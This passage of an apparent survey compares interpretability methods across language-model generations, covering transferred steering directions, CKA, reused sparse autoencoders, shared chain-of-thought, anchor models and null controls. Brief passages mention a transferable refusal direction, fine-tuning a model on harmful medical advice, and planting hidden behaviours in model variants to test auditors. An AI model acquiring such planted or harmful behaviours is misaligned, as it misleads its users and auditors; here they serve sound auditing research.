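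The 98% on TruthfulQA may also be weaker evidence of shared knowledge than it seems. Llama 3.2 1B's own direction raised its accuracy there from 30% to 73% but lowered its accuracy on ARC from 37% to 34%. A model this small probably hasn't learned the truth about so many misconceptions. The direction may instead reflect how true answers in this dataset tend to be worded, for instance more cautiously, and a direction for cautious wording would transfer easily between models.

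*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that carrying over a probe also takes more care than carrying over a steering direction. Suppose the target's activations match the source's except that the second coordinate is ten times as large. A steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), because the target's activations have to move ten times as far along the second coordinate. A probe that adds the two coordinates needs weights of (1, 0.1) to give the same score. Armstrong and colleagues didn't need a separate rule for probes, because they mapped the example prompts' activations and rebuilt each tool from the mapped activations.

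### Similar activations and similar effects

Usama and Chang are much less optimistic. They compared models without fitting a map, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to one another. With one row of activations per problem and each column centred on zero,

$$CKA(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^T X\|_F^2}{\|X^T X\|_F \, \|Y^T Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Take four problems and a model with a single coordinate, whose values of 1, 1, −1 and −1 separate maths from history. A second model's coordinate has values of 1, −1, 1 and −1, which separate easy problems from hard ones. Their CKA is 0. A third model with both coordinates scores 0.71 against either of them. None of these scores depends on whether a model uses its coordinates to answer.

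Usama and Chang gave 14 models 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness, and tested two larger models as a check on scale. They split each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

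The 0.274 figure is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.84 halfway through their models and 0.76 at the final block. Usama and Chang themselves report 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. Different prompts and ways of selecting layers may explain some of the gap, but the sharp drop needs replication before anyone relies on it.

High CKA isn't strong evidence of shared learning. In Usama and Chang's experiments, pairs of untrained models scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. Pairs of trained models also had higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Two models' activations can evidently be similar for reasons unrelated to how the models use them.

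To test whether the part of the activations that best predicted correctness also affects answers, Usama and Chang removed it. This changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a larger test. They also switched off single attention heads. Switching off the most influential head changed 43 to 63% of answers in four models that they class as using multi-head attention, and 20% in two that they class as grouped-query. The test used 30 problems per model, and six models are too few to separate the effect of attention design from that of other differences between the models. As Usama and Chang acknowledge, removing a whole head disrupts the model broadly, so these figures measure how much a model depends on one head and are little help in understanding its reasoning.

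A direction can also work in another model despite low similarity. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports tests of emotion directions transferred between models that process both images and text. In pairs that included Ministral-3, mapped directions derived from text had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles, but they still steered the target model selectively. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.18 is a real resemblance, though few people would have predicted from it that steering would work. It is therefore better to test a direction's effect in another model directly than to infer it from similarity.

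### Shared directions and shared reasoning

The optimistic and pessimistic studies agree more than their titles suggest. Llama 3.1 8B gets 34% right on TruthfulQA when it ranks answers by probability, while its correctness direction gets 78% right. The model therefore makes little use of the information in that direction when choosing an answer. This fits Usama and Chang's finding that removing information about correctness rarely changes an answer. Armstrong and colleagues' results on correctness and sentiment are thus good evidence that models hold similar information, but weak evidence that they use it in the same way. Their finding that a refusal direction has nearly the same effect in other models is better evidence of a shared mechanism, though a simple one.

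Neither study tested whether a computation with several steps carries over. Armstrong and colleagues list circuits and sparse autoencoder features as untested, and Usama and Chang's prediction about reasoning circuits rests on CKA. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. A second model might also represent Texas as a direction, which a linear map could carry over perfectly, yet produce "Austin" directly from "Dallas" without using that direction. To check whether the second model uses it, researchers would have to repeat the original swap of Texas for California there.

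Multi-step computations may carry over best where a problem has few possible solutions. Usama and Chang suggest this to explain why maths differed from the other three subjects in another of their results. CKA was higher in maths on problems that most models solved (0.89, against 0.76 on those that most failed), but in the other subjects it was higher on problems that most models failed. They acknowledge that they thought of the explanation after seeing the data. It also calls for caution because even two-digit addition has more than one solution, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel paths show.

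### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Researchers can often apply a base model's sparse autoencoder directly to its chat version, because the chat version starts from the base model's weights and usually keeps most of its internal coordinates. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained an autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to conversations with later versions.

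Researchers usually test whether an autoencoder trained on a base model works on the chat version by replacing the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as little damage to Gemma 2 9B's chat version as autoencoders trained on the chat version. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the prediction loss rose by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. That test used web text instead of conversations, so it is weak evidence about behaviour specific to chat.

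Autoencoders trained on a base model don't always work on a fine-tuned version of it. They failed on the first-generation Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), base-model autoencoders worked on the instruction-trained version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, except at the deepest layer tested. Reuse therefore needs to be checked on each new release, even if it worked on the previous one.

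An autoencoder can also remain useful after pruning, in which developers set some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation needed to run it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 3. They left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained, and 2.4% after a pruning method called Wanda had removed half the weights. When a cruder method removed the smallest weights instead, the unexplained share was 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

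These tests show that the old features can still reconstruct the new activations, but not that their labels are still right. A feature labelled "legal clauses" could start responding to the chat model's disclaimers without any rise in reconstruction error. *Gemma Scope* suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An autoencoder trained on the base model could miss those few and still pass these tests, although someone auditing the chat model might care about them most.

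### Explanations passed between reasoning models

Any language model can read another model's chain of thought without translation. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had another language model delete any explicit statement of the answer from one model's reasoning, then placed that reasoning inside the thinking section of other models and checked whether they reached the same answer.

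On medical calculations, giving models the same reasoning raised their rate of agreement from 25% to 66%. On a task where models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62% with reasoning that researchers had assembled sentence by sentence from several models. Some of the gain on medical calculations could come from models finishing the same sum, because the reasoning may still contain every number they need after the final answer is deleted.

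Agreement rose on wrong answers as well as right ones. When all five models used the smallest model's reasoning in place of their own, their average accuracy on the medical calculations was 23%, below the 29% they got with no reasoning. But reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B raised OpenThinker-7B's accuracy from 24% to 44%.

This kind of transfer does not test faithfulness. If a text leads five different models to the same answer, it probably contains a persuasive argument about the problem, but it may not reflect how the model that wrote it reached its own answer. This is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations from other models gave most of the benefit of a model's own.

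Training can also change how well reasoning transfers. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on the medical calculations. Agreement among the five models that received its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a Llama model, both rose. A newer model's reasoning could therefore make other models agree more often without making them more accurate.

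### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence on mapped directions comes from models released in 2024. Armstrong and colleagues used only models from that year (Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and an early Mistral), and Usama and Chang's models overlap heavily with these. Trott's Pythia models are older and smaller. The work on emotion directions includes the newer Ministral-3, and Pal and colleagues used reasoning models from 2025 but studied only their text. None of these studies carried a direction into a state-space model or a large mixture-of-experts model, and none tested a jump of several generations, such as carrying a probe from a 2024 model to a 2026 one.

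Fitting a map across such a gap requires both models' activations on the same prompts, but these can be recorded at different times. A laboratory could therefore save an old model's activations before retiring it and fit the map when a successor arrives. It would have to choose the prompts in advance, and even a large collection can easily miss what a tool reads, as Armstrong and colleagues' ARC result shows. Outside researchers couldn't do this for closed models.

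## Comparing explanation methods across model generations

Researchers usually test a new explanation method on the models available at the time. Two methods from different years may therefore never have been tested on the same model, in which case readers can't tell from the published scores which is better.

Suppose method A scores 0.60 on an old model and method B scores 0.70 on a new one. B may be the better method, or every method may score higher on the new model. To find out, someone has to run B on the old model and A on the new one. Say B scores 0.55 on the old model. The table shows two possible scores for A on the new one.

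| | Old model | New model, if A does well | New model, if A does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Method B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A's lead | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

If A scores 0.75, it is better than B on both models, although the published scores favoured B. If A scores 0.62, it is better than B on the old model but worse on the new one, so the ranking depends on the model.

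Statisticians call the change in A's lead an interaction:

$$I = (A_{new} - B_{new}) - (A_{old} - B_{old})$$

The interaction is 0 if method A scores 0.75 on the new model and −0.13 if A scores 0.62. It is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the errors of four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.04, the interaction has a standard error of 0.08. An interaction of −0.13 is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the reversal in the table could plausibly be noise.

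Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports thousands of defensible versions of a circuit analysis of one model on one task. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour came from early layers (41% of versions) and that it came from late layers (28%). Two versions picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. A fair comparison of two methods should therefore repeat each analysis with several reasonable settings.

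### Every method on every model

A crossed design runs every explanation method on every model. Many studies vary only the methods or only the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that trying several methods on one model helps a user choose a method for that model, while trying one method on several models shows whether its explanations are stable.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested two attribution methods on seven language models and four tasks in a small crossed design. They kept only the fifth of the tokens that a method ranked highest and measured how much of the original prediction survived. For example, a model might give "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty review 0.50. If "gorgeous seductive" alone gets 0.72, the two words preserve $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the signal. They repeated this with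 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation gets about 50%.

These are the win rates for five of the models on e-SNLI sentence pairs:

| Model | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 29.5% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 53.9% |

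Attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and on GPT-2, gradients did worse than random tokens. But someone who had tested attention only on GPT-2 and gradients only on Llama 3.1 would compare 64.0% with 97.2% and choose gradients.

Which method did best also depended on the test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the low-ranked words with words from other examples instead of deleting them, attention's win rate on Llama 3.2 fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient method's stayed at about 83%. So even a table comparing every method on every model would apply only to the test used to produce it.

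A larger crossed study is more encouraging. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods that trace a model's output back to documents in its training data, using seven fine-tuned models from three families. How much the methods agreed depended on the task but was consistent across model families and sizes. This consistency doesn't show that the same methods remain the most accurate, because two methods could agree to the same extent on every model and still swap places in quality. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) scored methods of this kind on three tasks, and none was best at all three.

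Crossed designs quickly come to require a lot of computation. Ten methods and eight models make 80 combinations, or 1,200 runs with five tasks and three random seeds. Each new model adds ten combinations, some of which need a newly trained sparse autoencoder. A new method has to run on all eight older models, which is impossible if a developer has withdrawn one.

### A few shared anchor models

To reduce the number of tests, each research group can test its method on two shared anchor models and one model of its own choice. Ten methods then need 30 method-model combinations instead of 80. The anchors should have open weights so that later groups can still run them.

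Researchers can compare methods directly on the anchors. They can also estimate a missing score by assuming that A's lead over B is the same everywhere:

$$\hat{A}_{new} = B_{new} + (A_{anchor} - B_{anchor})$$

With the old model in the first example as the anchor, the estimate is $0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75$. This is exact if there is no interaction, and 0.13 too high if A scores 0.62. A second anchor from another generation provides a check, because a lead that differs between the two anchors probably won't hold on a third model.

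In Basu and Chakraborty's results, a researcher using GPT-2 as the only anchor would have picked the right winner in 21 of the 24 combinations on the other six models, largely because attention nearly always won. But the size of the lead didn't carry over. Attention led the gradient by 34.5 points on GPT-2's sentence pairs. Adding that to the gradient's 97.2% on Llama 3.1 gives attention an impossible estimated win rate of 131.7%.

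Anchors have a longer history in ability testing, where people who take two versions of a test link the scales. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that language models suit this role better than people because they can answer every question without getting tired or improving with practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses overlapping results to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

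This work also shows where anchors fail. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a rising curve for each benchmark, which forces all benchmarks to rank the models in the same order. It therefore offers a separate correction for models that are unusually good or bad at one task. A single scale for explanation methods would likewise hide any reversal in their ranking. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that an anchor set may measure a future model poorly if the model's ability lies outside the range of the reference models. Its anchors are questions, and it generates new ones when a model is too strong for the existing ones. With anchor models, researchers could run every current method on both the old anchor and its replacement for a while. None of these four studies scores explanations, so the design is still untested for that purpose.

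### The same method on a random network

Even a complete table can mislead if some of the scores come from the method alone. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it involved many tests and no correction for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for explanation methods, called a null control, in which the researcher runs the same method on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its explanation of the trained model doesn't reflect anything the model learned.

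To turn this into a statistical test, researchers run the method on $B$ random networks and count how many score at least as high as the real model:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{random} \ge T_{real}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real model, $p$ is $1/21$, or 0.048.

*Dead Salmons* applied the test to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews worked well compared with guessing on every layer of BERT, but they did not do detectably better on any layer than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. Layers that fail the test may still contain the information, because even a random network passes on the identity of each word, and a probe can learn from examples that "great" tends to be positive.

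Some findings pass the test. For example, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained clearly more, so training had added some geographical structure.

A null control is especially useful for comparing model generations because each architecture has its own baseline. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on an old model and 0.60 on versions of it with random weights. On a new model with wider layers, the scores are 0.85 and 0.78. The raw score has risen by 0.05, but the gain over a random network has fallen from 0.20 to 0.07.

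A network with random weights can't write an explanation, so it is a poor control for self-explanations. Shuffled explanations, or explanations from another model, work better. For deletion tests, a suitable control is deleting random tokens or reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw deletion scores with win rates against random steps in 120 tests of chains of thought. The two measures gave different verdicts in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, the raw score was 0.95, but the steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

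Another useful control is an investigator without the tool. In *Pando* (2026), two gradient-based methods led in all three test scenarios, while most other white-box methods did about as well as an investigator who had only samples of the model's behaviour.

Null controls usually take little extra work. Some, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations, don't require retraining the model. But a null control can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a model in which two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with either component alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so two methods could find different circuits and both get perfect scores. To tell the circuits apart, researchers have to intervene on each component, for instance by setting one to 1 when the input is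 0.

### Four proposals from 2026

Researchers made four more proposals in 2026 relevant to comparing models. All four have been tested to some extent, but none of the tests compared successive generations of language models.

| Proposal | What researchers have tried | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Report stability for a model and method together | Two methods on three image classifiers | The same test on language models |
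| Explain the change between two models directly | Models and fine-tuned versions of them | Pairs from different generations |
| Grade methods by tiers of evidence | Four methods, with one of the graders a co-developer of all four | Independent grading |
| Test on several variants of a model | Variants with planted behaviours | The same set of variants for each generation |

#### Stability of a model and method together

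An explanation method is stable if its results stay similar under changes that shouldn't matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes running a method several times with different random seeds and averaging the similarity of every pair of results. This average depends on the method as well as the model, so a higher average for one model doesn't by itself show that the model is more explainable than another.

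Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that an explanation's stability depends on the explanation method as well as the model. In an experiment on chest X-rays, they trained three image classifiers and used two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to highlight the regions behind each diagnosis. They measured how much the highlighted region changed between an early and a late stage of training by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels each with 80 in common score $80/120 = 0.67$.

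| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable classifier when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 images that all three classifiers got right at both stages, so corrected mistakes can't explain the difference. They conclude that researchers making a claim about stability should either name the explanation method or base the claim on several methods.

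The result shows that stability doesn't depend on the model alone, but only the top two places changed. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the model also made a consistent difference. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because if later training changed what a classifier relied on, a faithful explanation should change too.

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger study of tabular data. No method was consistently the most stable across datasets, and more accurate predictions didn't come with more stable explanations. A more accurate new generation of language models may therefore be no easier to explain consistently, though language models differ greatly from models of tabular data.

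#### Explaining the change directly

Someone who wants to know why a new model behaves differently could explain each model separately and compare the results. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, consider this insufficient. They want an explanation method to take the old model, the new model and the intervention that turned one into the other, and to return an account of the change. They set ten requirements in four groups:

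- **Comparability:** test both models on the same inputs; locate the change in particular components; pick out differences that track the change in behaviour.
- **Validity:** check that the result survives rewording and retraining; use a placebo to show that the intervention caused it.
- **Actionability:** make a causal claim that an experiment could refute; identify something that developers can adjust.
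- **Monitoring:** find when in training the change began; link each claim to its data and settings; state plainly which findings are only correlations.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters on harmful medical advice and another, the placebo, on correct advice. They then counted how often each model recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies. The original model recommended it in 29% of cases. Harmful training lowered the rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while the placebo's rate didn't change significantly.

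When Ciaperoni and colleagues applied a gradient method to the harmful model alone, "headache" scored as the most important word in one prompt. When they subtracted the original model's scores, they found that "mild" had gained the most importance. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on both models' activations. Among the 20 features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the harmful model's 20 most active features, so someone who studied only that model would have missed what training had suppressed.

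The strongest evidence came from copying activations between the models. The two differed most in the third-to-last layer. Copying the original's activations into that layer of the harmful model raised its rate of urgent-care advice by 11.8 points, and copying in the other direction lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points. Copying at an early layer didn't produce a significant recovery. This is evidence that the third-to-last layer affects the advice, but it doesn't show what the layer computes.

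They discuss the objection that behavioural tests already show what changed, so nobody needs an explanation. They reply that tests alone can't anticipate later changes or guide repairs. Their experiment supports the point about repairs, since adjusting the identified layer made the advice safer. They didn't test whether such an explanation predicts later changes.

Two generations would be much harder to compare than a model and its fine-tuned copy. The copy has the same tokens and layers, which let researchers subtract scores word by word and move activations directly between the models. A new generation may split text differently and have a different number of layers, so researchers would first need a map between the two sets of activations. The placebo is a bigger obstacle because, if data, architecture and post-training all changed at once, isolating one of them could require training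 a second new model, which usually only the developer could do.

#### Grading methods by evidence

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grades instead of a single score. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers, which demand progressively stronger evidence:

1. The model is accurate, and the explanation reflects how it works and is useful for the task.
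2. Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently, preferably without knowing which are controls.
3. Explanations are stable and mean the same thing to different users.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
5. Its explanations lead to predictions that new experiments confirm.

They graded four methods. The iterative random forest, which finds interacting variables in biological data, received the top grade, "robust", on three tiers. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five gene effects that a version of this method had suggested. Neither of the two methods for explaining language models, CD-T and SPEX, received the top grade on any tier.

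These grades illustrate the framework but are weak evidence that it works. Yu helped to develop all four methods, and the iterative random forest inspired the framework's principles, so that method's success is unsurprising. The fourth tier also concentrates on new tasks and datasets, so a grade used across model generations should at least be reported with the models the evidence came from. A method could earn the grade on BERT and fail on a mixture-of-experts model.

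*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) grades individual claims by whether they go beyond what the study's type of evidence, such as a correlation or an intervention, can support. For example, a study that only trains a probe shouldn't claim that the model uses the information the probe detects. Four language models acting as graders judged that between 34% and 51% of published claims went beyond their evidence, a range that shows how much the result depends on the grader. But the grading needs only the paper, so it can still be done after a developer has withdrawn the model.

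*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) sorts its advice by effort. Reporting results for all test cases rather than a few successes takes little effort, while deletion tests need more computing but no laboratory. This arrangement would suit small research groups better than a five-tier scheme that ends in new experiments.

#### Several variants of each model

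Szablewski and colleagues advise planting each behaviour in several ways. In a crossed design, this would give each combination of method and model several scores instead of one. Suppose method A scores 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 on three variants, and method B scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Both average 0.40, but B is the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour arose.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest a substitute for the realistic variants, which need the developer's original training data. They used preference pairs to plant the behaviour in a finished model, then trained a student from a different base model on the finished model's responses. These students were at least as hard to interpret as the realistic variants and took far fewer resources to make. An outside group could use this approach on each new open model, but the work would still grow, since five variants of each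 of eight models would turn 80 combinations into 400.

### Frozen models and current ones

Anchor models keep comparisons consistent only if they stay the same, but results on fixed anchors may not carry over to newer models. A method that works best on GPT-2 may be of little use for explaining a reasoning model with mixture-of-experts layers. Researchers may also tune their methods to a familiar set of anchors, which would raise scores without improving the methods on other models.

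To find out whether explanation methods have improved since 2024, researchers need to run the 2024 methods and the new ones on the same models. If the models change as well, a higher score could mean better methods or models that are easier to explain. Results on old models can't show whether anyone can explain the models now in use, so researchers also have to test current models, even if the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

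A frozen set of anchor models is still useful for choosing a method only as long as its ranking of methods predicts the ranking on newer models. Researchers can check this by running a few methods that need little compute on both the anchors and each new release. Using more methods makes a chance match less likely, since two methods would come out in the same order half the time by chance, but four would do so only one time in 24. If the rankings stop matching, researchers can still use the anchors to measure progress in methods, but not to choose a method for a new model.
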